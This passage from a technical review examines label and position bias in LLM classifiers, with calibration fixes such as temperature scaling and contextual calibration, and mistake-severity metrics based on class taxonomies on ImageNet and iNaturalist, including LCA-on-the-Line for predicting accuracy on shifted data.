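| Recall for "not applicable" | 2% | 82% | 90% |
| Recall for "complied" | under 26% | 35% | 49% |

GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" for 95.5% of these pairs, six times the analysts' share. The entropy of its answers is about 0.31 bits, compared with 1.08 bits for the human labels. It answered "complied" only 233 times, although that was the correct label for 914 pairs, so it could have identified at most 26% of them.

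Gemini is the most accurate of the three models, but a program that always answered "not applicable" would be more accurate still, at 73.9%. Gemini also found only 13% of the pairs that the analysts labelled "not complied". An auditor using GPT-4.1 to look for gaps would miss almost none, but only 16% of the model's warnings would be right.

### Where the 95.5% comes from

The human-labelled subset contains only pairs on which the models disagreed, which exaggerates GPT-4.1's preference for "not complied". When GPT-4.1 answered "not applicable", the other two models nearly always agreed, so the pair counted as unanimous and was not sent to the analysts. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 gave this answer for about 6,400 pairs, of which only about 165 are in the subset. The preference is much weaker but still strong across all the labelled pairs, where GPT-4.1 answered "not complied"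 about 64% of the time, compared with 29% of the reference labels. If the unanimous labels are right, its recall for "not applicable" is about 50% on the whole benchmark, compared with 2% on the subset.

A model can also give one label often because that label is often correct. This isn't the main explanation for GPT-4.1, since "not complied" is fairly rare among the human labels. The instructions may explain part of the skew. Under the prompt, any required disclosure missing from the passage counted as not complied with. A paragraph on revenue lacks everything that a leasing rule requires, so a literal reading would give "not complied" where the analysts chose "not applicable". All three models received the same prompt, so the benchmark can't separate this literal reading from a preference for the label itself. Rewording the instructions or renaming the labels would help separate the two.

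Uneven true labels are unlikely to explain the skew in two other experiments. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) used 597 drawings, with the six possible scores about equally common. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved it. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), two older models sorted the same students into active and reflective learners but favoured opposite labels, so the data can't justify both skews. GPT-4o identified 65 of the 73 reflective learners but only 23 of the 80 active ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 3 of the reflective learners and 78 of the active ones.

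### Why one temperature cannot repair a preference

Akasukpe and colleagues also tried to correct the models' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a single number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the human-labelled pairs.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
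|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.36 | 0.811 | 0.508 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 0.215 | 0.123 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.211 | 0.276 |

Gemini's error fell by over two fifths, but GPT-4.1 remained badly overconfident. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of every label's probability by the same number, so it never changes the labels' order. Suppose a model gives a pair whose correct label is "not applicable" probabilities of 0.60 for "not complied", 0.35 for "not applicable" and 0.05 for "complied". A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. Higher temperatures bring all three closer to one third, but "not complied" remains the most probable label.

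GPT-4.1's accuracy on the subset is therefore 18.3% at any temperature. Its ECE cannot fall below about 0.15, because the highest of three probabilities is at least one third. The actual ECE is much higher, at 0.508, probably because the researchers fitted the temperature on all 20,000 pairs to the models' combined answers instead of the human labels. GPT-4.1 agrees with the majority vote on about 71% of those pairs, so a confidence of around 70% would suit that target but be too high for the disputed pairs. A better target could have lowered the ECE further without correcting any answers.

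Using a separate weight for each label can change the predicted label. If the model in the example is biased towards the three labels by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 regardless of the text, dividing each label's probability by that bias and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.28, 0.56 and 0.16, which makes "Not applicable" the predicted label.

With enough human labels, the correction can also depend on the text. Akasukpe and colleagues trained a classifier on the analysts' labels, using the three models' probabilities and a numerical representation of the two paragraphs. In cross-validation, it was right on 82.4% of the disputed pairs, with an ECE of 0.068, whereas a simple majority vote was right on 64.1%.

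### Measuring the preference

Without labelled data, it is hard to estimate how far a model leans towards each label. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimated this using inputs with no content. They showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, then put "N/A" in place of a third review. A model without a preference would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. They then divided the probabilities for real inputs by the content-free ones, as in the example above. They call this contextual calibration, by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale. Calibration in this sense is different from the match between probabilities and frequencies.

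The correction raised accuracy a lot where the model had been doing badly. When the largest GPT-3 sorted news stories into four topics with no examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with eight examples in the prompt, where the model was already doing well, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%.

Content-free inputs work less well for pairs of texts, which is the format of the IFRS task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when both texts are "N/A", a model tends to answer that one follows from the other, perhaps because the texts are identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts instead. The batch calibration method, as *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes it, averages the model's predictions over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. That average also reflects the true class mix, so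 a label that is common in the data could look like one the model favours. Uneven classes caused the same problem for the nuclear norm.

If labels are available, the variation of per-class accuracy is a more direct measure. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use the relative standard deviation:

RSD = √[ (1/K) Σ (aᵢ − a)² ] / a

Here aᵢ is the accuracy on class i (its recall), a is the overall accuracy and K is the number of classes. RSD is 0 when the model does equally well on every class. For the human-labelled IFRS pairs, the recalls above give an RSD of about 0.46 for Claude, 0.53 for Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-4.1. Claude's accuracy is therefore the most even across classes, although Gemini is more accurate. RSD doesn't show which label a model favours, so the confusion matrix is needed too.

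Reif and Schwartz tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. For the Llama-2 models, RSD was at least 0.6 with two or fewer examples in the prompt and about 0.4 with eight. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it substantially worsened the bias of models trained to follow instructions. Their own correction removes one labelled example at a time from the prompt, asks the model to label it, and estimates the bias from the results. With 8 or 16 examples, this worked much better than the content-free methods, but considerable bias remained.

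### Letters and positions in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, the labels A to D have no meaning of their own and the right answer can go under any of them, so a model's preference for one label is easy to demonstrate. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with each letter correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full test was 53.1%, but rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

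The letters mattered more than the order of the options. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of the recalls for the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could appear beside any option, reduced it only to 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0.

Cyclic permutation corrects for both causes. The model answers each question once for every rotation of the options, and the evaluator averages the results, so a four-option test takes four times as much computation. *GYROval* (2026) cites results on MMLU in which this reduced the spread of the recalls by 8.7 points and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Zheng and colleagues developed a version that needs less computation. It estimates the preference from rotations of a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and divides it out of the remaining answers. Neither method carries over directly to the IFRS task,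 because an evaluator can reorder its three labels but cannot make "not complied" mean "complied".

Spreading answers more evenly doesn't always improve them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested models that grade texts by choosing from a list of scores. Permuting the list balanced the positions but improved agreement with human ratings only for models that had a strong bias to begin with.

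### Newer models

Position bias is weaker in recent large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving every right answer to one letter and measured the gap between the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the gap on the English test was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. A model with a small gap in one language can still have a large one in another. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even when asked to reason step by step.

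*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no position bias in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from law school admission tests. These models answered about 98% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a preference to show. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that could detect position bias mainly when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed no bias on the law questions, missed 87% of the "not complied" pairs in the disputed IFRS subset.

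*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) provides a close comparison, using 2026 models and fixed labels with meanings of their own. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned one of three labels to English translations of Pali texts. On 500 items with human labels, they matched the human label 73.0%, 71.0% and 72.6% of the time, respectively. The panel's combined labels caught 93.4% of the major errors but reported too many minor ones. The panel leaned less towards finding fault than GPT-4.1 did, though on a different task and with items chosen to include many errors.

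Large differences in performance between classes also persist. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested how well models sort reports of attacks by type, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95 for bombings but only 0.07 for the leftover category "unknown". Two smaller models trained on labelled examples scored 0.65 and 0.61 on "unknown", because they had learned from the examples when human coders use that label.

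## How far off the mistakes are on ImageNet and iNaturalist

An auditor can read every kind of error from the confusion matrix when there are only three IFRS labels, but this is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To measure how bad the errors are, researchers often use distances in a class taxonomy instead. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, which supplies the taxonomy.

The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition calculated an error measure based on this tree until 2012, when they dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the ordinary error rates. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) returned to the severity of mistakes by comparing well-known networks from several years. It found that newer networks made far fewer mistakes, but that the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

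### Distance in the tree

The LCA distance between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, meaning the number of steps from that ancestor down to its furthest leaf. Suppose a small tree divides "object" into animals and vehicles, animals into dogs and cats, and vehicles into cars and lorries. Dogs, cats, cars and lorries each contain two classes. The distances for a picture of a Samoyed, a breed of dog, are as follows.

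| Answer | Lowest common ancestor | LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| Samoyed | Samoyed | 0 |
| Husky | Dog | 1 |
| Siamese cat | Animal | 2 |
| Taxi | Object | 3 |

Mistake severity is averaged over only the wrong predictions. The average hierarchical distance covers all test images and counts each correct prediction as 0, so it equals the error rate multiplied by the mistake severity. If all models have about the same mistake severity, their average hierarchical distance is roughly proportional to their error rate, which explains the competition organisers' result.

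For each image, the average hierarchical distance over the top k predictions is the mean distance from the true class to the k most probable classes. If the top three classes for the Samoyed are Samoyed, husky and taxi, the value is (0 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.33. Replacing the taxi with a Siamese cat lowers it to 1. At least k − 1 of the k classes are always wrong, so even a perfect classifier scores above 0 when k is greater than 1.

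Bertinetto and colleagues point out that the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height, so a distance of 2 is not simply twice as bad as a distance of 1. In the small tree, ancestors at heights 1, 2 and 3 have 2, 4 and 8 classes under them. Distances from different trees are not comparable, because a deeper tree allows larger ones.

### Training for milder mistakes

Standard training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. The loss is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a husky or a taxi. Bertinetto and colleagues tested two ways to change this.

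Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of the true class into steps down the tree:

P(Samoyed) = P(animal) × P(dog, given animal) × P(Samoyed, given dog)

The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these steps, each weighted by exp(−α × depth). Mistakes near the root therefore count more, and a higher α increases the difference. Suppose one model gives 0.5 each to Samoyed and husky, and another gives 0.5 each to Samoyed and taxi. Both have an ordinary cross-entropy of 0.69. With α = 0.5, the hierarchical version is 0.15 for the first model and 0.42 for the second.

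Soft labels change the target instead. Standard training aims for a probability of 1 for the true class C and 0 for the others, but a soft label gives each class A a share that falls with its distance from C:

share of A = exp(−β × d(A, C)) / Σ exp(−β × d(B, C))

Here d is the LCA distance divided by the height of the tree, and the sum covers every class B. In the small tree with β = 4, the target for a Samoyed is 68% Samoyed, 18% husky, 5% for each cat and 1% for each vehicle. With a large β, nearly all the probability goes to the true class, as in standard training.

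Bertinetto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of two datasets, tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist 2019. The first has 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13. The second has photographs of 1,010 species, with a biological taxonomy. The table shows the test-set results. Where a row gives two settings, the first is for tieredImageNet-H.

| Training | Error, tieredImageNet-H | Mistake severity | Error, iNaturalist | Mistake severity |
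|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 6.97 | 44.0% | 2.43 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 or 0.1 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 44.0% | 2.33 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 52.1% | 2.16 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 44.0% | 2.35 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 or 10 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 55.5% | 2.10 |

On iNaturalist, the weak settings lowered mistake severity slightly without raising the error rate. The strong settings lowered it further but raised the error rate by 8 to 12 percentage points. Bertinetto and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension between accuracy and the severity of mistakes.

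When they repeated the training with randomly shuffled trees, the hierarchical distances became much worse. The networks learn from what things look like, and related species or objects often look alike, so a tree built around danger instead of appearance might be harder to train on.

### A lower average from more mistakes

In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the mistakes had really improved. They retrained the same kinds of models and counted the mistakes at each distance. The strong settings had mostly added mild mistakes, while the number of severe ones had hardly changed.

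An extra mistake lowers the average severity if it is milder than the current average. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes at distance 1 and 50 at distance 3. Its total severity is 200 and its mistake severity is 200 / 100 = 2.0. If it makes 50 more mistakes at distance 1, the total rises to 250, but the mistake severity falls to 250 / 150 = 1.67.

In Bertinetto and colleagues' results on iNaturalist, soft labels with β = 10 reduced mistake severity from 2.43 to 2.10 but raised the average distance over all images from 1.07 to 1.16. Karthik and colleagues found that no earlier method was significantly better than standard training on average distance over all images.

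### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Karthik and colleagues proposed changing how a trained model picks its answer, without retraining it. Their method picks the answer with the lowest expected LCA distance, using the same kind of calculation as the earlier street-camera example.

For example, suppose the model gives 0.40 to taxi, 0.30 to Samoyed, 0.25 to husky and 0.05 to Siamese cat. "Taxi" is the most probable class, but its expected penalty is 3 × 0.60 = 1.80. The expected penalty for "Samoyed" is 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.55, the lowest of the four, so it becomes the answer. The method needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

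It rarely changes the first answer, however, because modern networks often give their top class a probability above 0.5. Karthik and colleagues prove that such a class always has the lowest expected cost. If taxi had a probability of 0.55, the expected cost of answering "taxi" would be at most 3 × 0.45 = 1.35, while that of answering with any animal would be at least 3 × 0.55 = 1.65.

The proof relies on tree distances, which are the same in both directions. Suppose instead that labelling a pedestrian as a car has a penalty of 10 and the reverse has a penalty of 1. If the probabilities are 0.8 for car and 0.2 for pedestrian, answering "car" has an expected penalty of 2 and answering "pedestrian" has an expected penalty of 0.8, so the less probable answer is better. Penalties based on consequences could change many more answers than a taxonomy does.

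Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) tested the method again in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*. For a model with standard training on iNaturalist, it reduced the average distance over all images only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85, and the error rate stayed at about 36.5%. The average distance fell much more over the top five predictions, from 1.97 to 1.32, and over the top 20, from 3.25 to 1.86.

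The longer lists improve partly because the measure can favor a class close to the top prediction over a more probable one. Suppose the model gives "taxi" 0.7, "Samoyed" 0.3 and everything else 0. Ranking by expected distance puts "taxi" first and the other class of car second, because it is close to "taxi" in the tree. "Samoyed" comes third, although it is the only other class with any probability. This order lowers the expected distance over the top two, but a person who checks only those two classes would miss the Samoyed.

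The method also depends on usable probabilities. On tieredImageNet-H, Karthik and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 1.6% for standard training and 57% for soft labels with β = 4. Temperature scaling reduced the soft-label error to 11%. When Garg and colleagues chose answers by expected cost, the standard model's error rate barely changed, but the soft-label model's error rate rose from 39.0% to 82.7% and its mistake severity rose from 6.60 to 7.54.

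Garg and colleagues suggest that the soft-label model's probabilities were too flat, and the formula supports this. With 608 classes and β = 4, the target for the true class can be at most 8.3%, because each of the other 607 classes receives at least e⁻⁴ times its share. When probabilities are this flat, the expected costs depend mostly on the shape of the tree, and classes with many close relatives have low expected costs whatever the picture shows.

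### Counting the mistakes at each distance

Garg and colleagues also plotted how many mistakes each method made at each distance. Their method, hierarchy-aware features (HAF), trains a classifier for every level of the tree and penalises disagreement between the levels. The table shows the mistakes on iNaturalist as percentages of the 40,737 test images, calculated from the accuracies they report for each level. Distances range from 1, for mistakes between the most closely related species, to 7, for mistakes between species whose branches meet only at the root.

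| | Standard | Standard, lowest expected cost | Soft labels, β = 4 | HAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 21.6% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| Distance 2 or 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Distance 4 | 6.9% | 6.7% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Distance 5 or 6 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Distance 7 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All mistakes | 36.4% | 36.5% | 74.7% | 36.4% |
| Mistake severity | 2.39 | 2.33 | 1.82 | 2.28 |
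| Average distance, all images | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.83 |

Soft labels have the best mistake severity but by far the most mistakes. Their total severity is 55,241, compared with 35,458 for standard training. They prevented about 150 mistakes at distance 7 but added almost 14,000 at distance 1 and more than 1,000 at distance 4. HAF prevented slightly more of the worst mistakes without raising the error rate, so its improvement is real. However, its total severity is only about 5% below standard training's.

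Whether a trade-off like the one soft labels make is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do. LCA distance treats the worst mistake on iNaturalist as only seven times as bad as the mildest, which may be far too little if a poisonous plant is confused with an edible one. It may also rank mistakes in the wrong order, since a poisonous species and an edible one can be closely related. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) lets testers set the penalty for each depth, which addresses the size of the penalties but not their order.

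Garg and colleagues point out that the average over all images is also biased. Correct answers count as 0, so it favours models that make fewer mistakes, even if those mistakes are worse. In 1,000 images, 100 mistakes at distance 1 give an average of 0.10, while 30 mistakes at distance 3 give 0.09. *Hier-COS* (2025) makes the same criticism.

A report on mistake severity therefore needs to include the tree, the error rate, the average distance over mistakes and the number of mistakes at each distance. The counts are the most informative because, together with the size of the test set, they are enough to calculate the error rate and both averages. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), for example, reports accuracy and both averages, and plots the mistakes by severity for five datasets. Its method made fewer severe mistakes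 than the alternatives on four of them, including ImageNet, and slightly more than one competitor on the fifth.

### Scoring answers in free text

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, can give a correct answer that is not one of the classes. For example, a model might call a Samoyed "a fluffy white dog". *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du et al., 2025) places such answers in a taxonomy and then scores them.

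To place an answer in the tree, their algorithm first uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare it with the name of every group and class. It then looks for a name that appears word for word in the answer, starting with the ten most similar names. If there is none, it looks for shared phrases of four, three or two words. If that also fails, it takes the most similar name, unless the best candidates are nearly tied, in which case it chooses the most specific group that contains enough of them.

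The score compares two paths, one from the root to the answer and one from the root to the true class. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that lies on the true path, and hierarchical recall is the share of the true path that lies on the answer's path. Their harmonic mean combines them into one number. In the small tree, the true path for a Samoyed is object, animal, dog, Samoyed.

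| Answer | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Husky | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Taxi | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A vague but correct answer has full precision and loses only recall, so a classifier could maximise precision by always answering "object". The harmonic mean of precision and recall prevents this, but it debatably scores "husky", which is wrong, higher than "animal", which is right. For answers at the bottom of this tree, precision and recall both equal 1 minus a quarter of the LCA distance. They therefore share the weaknesses of the average over all images, as *Hier-COS* also notes.

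Placing answers in the tree is the weakest step. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 answers by hand, and the best version of their algorithm chose exactly the same point for 47.1% of them, compared with 17.5% for exact text matching. Many of the other placements were close, with an average precision of 0.79 and recall of 0.82 against the manual ones. But some were far off. For example, the algorithm placed "Strawberry poison frog" at "animals" when the true class was the strawberry poison-dart frog, so a nearly perfect answer lost most of its credit.

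Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used this method to compare eight models, including GPT-4, and the ranking changed. On iNaturalist pictures, LLaVA came last by exact text matching but did well on hierarchical precision, because its answers were often vague but seldom wrong. GPT-4 led on every measure except precision and the harmonic mean, where Qwen-VL-Chat came first. However, these rankings need checking. They state that precision cannot be lower than recall when the true classes are at the bottom of the tree, yet their published precision is lower than recall for all eight models on both datasets.

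Closed questions avoid the placement problem. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) includes true/false and multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of objects at several levels of a taxonomy to test whether models stay reliable as the categories get finer.

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of a tree. The language model compares each answer with the true class and assigns it to one of six categories, from wrong to more specific than the label. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on pictures of cars and aircraft, with the two most specific categories combined.

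| Version | Exact or more specific | Slightly too general | Generic | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.0% | 12.8% | 74.5% | 0.6% | 8.1% |
| Prompt to "be specific" | 12.8% | 29.3% | 45.6% | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| After further training | 26.2% | 54.2% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Best of 64 attempts | 32.5% | 42.6% | 24.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The model could often have given more specific answers than it did. When Angheben and colleagues let it answer 64 times and kept the best attempt, about a third of its answers were exact. This is an upper limit, because a user would need to know the right answer to pick the best attempt. Their training method generates ten answers to each picture and rewards those at least as specific as the best of the ten, so the model isn't pushed to guess beyond what it can recognise.

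The model was trained on 3,000 pictures of birds. On flowers, food and pets, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 15%, while the share of exact or more specific answers rose from 39.5% to 69.0%. On cars and aircraft, answers also became more detailed, but the share of wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

Angheben and colleagues' specificity score has the same flaw as mistake severity, because it leaves out part of the test set. It averages only over answers that are not wrong, counting an exact answer as 1 and a generic one as 0.5. A model with 50 exact and 50 generic answers scores 0.75. If all 50 generic answers became wrong, its score would rise to 1. They therefore report the score together with the share of answers that are not wrong. But their categories don't measure how far off a wrong answer is, so calling a Samoyed a husky counts the same as calling it a taxi.

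## Whether the distance of mistakes predicts accuracy on new data

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) asked in *LCA-on-the-Line* whether the severity of a model's mistakes on familiar pictures predicts its accuracy on pictures of a different kind. If it does, an evaluator could compare models before collecting any new pictures. The label-free methods tested on ImageNet-C still need unlabelled new pictures.

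### Accuracy on the line

The simplest predictor of a model's accuracy on new data is its accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between models' accuracy before and after a distribution shift. It held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. It also held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

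The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

A single line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on new data also fits badly when model families are mixed, because each family has its own line. The vision-only models here learn from ImageNet pictures and their class labels. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures with captions, and can then classify ImageNet pictures without training on its labels. In the results of Shi and colleagues, the vision-only ResNet-50 correctly classifies 73.3% of ImageNet pictures but only 23.5% of sketches. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 correctly classifies 57.9% of ImageNet pictures and 33.2% of sketches.

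### The distance formula

Shi and colleagues use the WordNet tree but count classes instead of steps:

distance = I(true class) − I(lowest common ancestor), where I(node) = −log₂ p(node)

Here p(node) is the share of all classes that lie under the node. With 1,000 classes, each class has p = 0.001, and the distance reduces to log₂ m, where m is the number of classes under the common ancestor. A mistake within a group of two classes scores 1, one within a group of 100 scores 6.64, and one between classes that share only the root scores 9.97. Counting classes makes the result less sensitive to branches with many levels but few classes.

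The average covers only wrong predictions, so it is mistake severity computed with a different distance measure. The published formula divides by the number of images in the dataset, but the values are only possible as averages over the mistakes. ResNet-18 scored 6.64 with an error rate of 30.2%. If that score were an average over all images, the mean distance per mistake would be 22, more than twice the maximum possible distance.

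### What the 75 models show

The test used 36 vision-only and 39 vision-language models, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The vision-language group is less varied than its size suggests, because 37 of its models are versions of CLIP or its open reproduction, OpenCLIP. The new data were the five sets used earlier to rank models by nuclear norm: ImageNet-V2, sketches, renditions, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Each cell below gives two R² values for predicting accuracy on the new data, the first from accuracy on ImageNet and the second from the distance of mistakes on ImageNet.

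| New data | All 75 models | Vision-only | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962, 0.339 | 0.996, 0.976 | 0.996, 0.956 |
| Sketches | 0.075, 0.816 | 0.824, 0.798 | 0.860, 0.850 |
| Renditions | 0.020, 0.779 | 0.801, 0.768 | 0.851, 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009, 0.704 | 0.523, 0.549 | 0.578, 0.691 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273, 0.915 | 0.900, 0.908 | 0.945, 0.936 |

Across all the models, the distance of mistakes predicts accuracy on the four harder sets far better than ImageNet accuracy does. Within a family of models, distance has almost no advantage. ImageNet accuracy has the higher R² in six of the ten within-family comparisons, and distance has a large lead only for vision-language models on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet itself, accuracy and distance are closely related within a family, with an R² of 0.973 for vision-only models and 0.938 for vision-language models, but the R² falls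 to 0.174 when the families are mixed. The ImageNet organisers found that a hierarchical measure ranks models in the same order as the error rate, which therefore holds within a family but not across the two.

ImageNet-V2 is the exception. Its pictures were collected by repeating ImageNet's original process, so they look much like ImageNet's. Shi and colleagues suggest that the vision-only models are more accurate there because the patterns they learned from ImageNet still apply. An evaluator therefore needs to know roughly how different the new pictures will be before choosing a predictor.

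Someone who knows which family a model belongs to could use a separate accuracy line for each family. On sketches, the mean absolute prediction error was 0.099 for the vision-only accuracy line and 0.077 for the vision-language one, compared with 0.093 for a single distance line. On ObjectNet, the single distance line did better, with an error of 0.048 against 0.068 and 0.052. These comparisons are rough because the researchers rescaled the values before fitting. Across all 75 models, distance also had lower errors on the four harder sets than the method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which uses how often pairs of models agree on the new data. But that method needs no labels for the new pictures, whereas fitting an accuracy or distance line requires knowing some models' accuracy on the new data. Without those known accuracies, distance can rank models but not estimate their accuracy.

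### Milder mistakes or just more of them

As the previous section showed, extra mild mistakes can lower mistake severity, and that could be happening here. ResNet-50 made 267 mistakes per 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an average distance of 6.54. The CLIP model made 421, with an average of 6.33. Averaged over all pictures, with correct predictions counted as zero, the distance is 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 2.66 for CLIP, so the ranking reverses. CLIP would still average 6.33 per mistake if it made all of ResNet-50's mistakes and 154 more with an average distance of 5.96.

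This is plausible because training on ImageNet labels teaches a model how the benchmark distinguishes two breeds of dog, and CLIP did not train on those labels. A low distance may therefore partly identify models that did not train on ImageNet labels. Those models also learned from larger and more varied data, which earlier work had linked to better results on new pictures.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) recommends comparing the severity of mistakes only within one model or between models of similar accuracy. Among the 18 vision-language models it tested on naming organisms, the one with the mildest mistakes ranked 12th on exact answers. The comparison of CLIP with ResNet-50 goes against this recommendation because the two models differ in accuracy.

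Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a model that always chose the closest wrong class would have a very low distance and an accuracy of zero.

### Why near misses might transfer

They explain the correlation by the features a model has learned to use. A model might recognise an ostrich by its long legs and neck, or by the grass that often surrounds it. The first model will tend to mistake ostriches for flamingos and cranes, while the second might mistake them for lions, because lions also appear on grass. A drawing of an ostrich keeps the legs and neck but may leave out the grass. If related classes share the features that survive such changes, near misses on familiar data suggest that a model relies on those features.

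They illustrate this with simulated data. Four classes form two pairs, and the two classes in each pair have similar values on one feature. A second feature separates all four classes more cleanly, but its values don't reflect the pairing. They trained one model on each feature, then tested both models on new data that lacked the second feature.

| Model relies on | Error, familiar data | Distance of mistakes | Error, new data |
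|---|---|---|---|
| The feature that follows the pairs | 32.9% | 1.005 | 32.0% |
| The feature that ignores the pairs | 14.2% | 2.000 | 75.0% |

The second model has the same error on the new data as guessing among four classes, but this result follows from the simulation's design. If the new data had lacked the first feature instead, the model with the more distant mistakes would have transferred better. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that real networks behave this way.

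Evidence from real pictures complicates the link between the distance of mistakes and accuracy on new data. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the objects from ImageNet pictures, filled in the backgrounds and ran 35 classifiers on the results. About 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. They measured closeness from the weights of trained classifiers, not from WordNet. Backgrounds alone can therefore produce near misses. For example, a model given a picture of only water may answer with the wrong aquatic animal, which is a mild mistake even if the model has learned nothing about the animal.

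### Aligning predictions with the taxonomy

A correlation across existing models can't separate the effect of distance from other differences between the model families. Comparing versions of the same model is a better test. Shi and colleagues took six trained vision-only networks, kept their features fixed and retrained the final layer with an added loss that encouraged it to give more probability to classes close to the true one in WordNet. They then averaged the layer's weights with those of a normally trained layer.

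Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the four harder sets, it rose for every network, by between 0.1 and 6.0 points. ResNet-50 gained the most, from 36.5% to 42.5% on renditions, while the other five networks gained at most 3.5 points. Averaging the weights explains part of these gains. For ResNet-18 on renditions, averaging without the taxonomy raised accuracy from 31.9% to 32.7%, and adding the taxonomy raised it to 33.8%.

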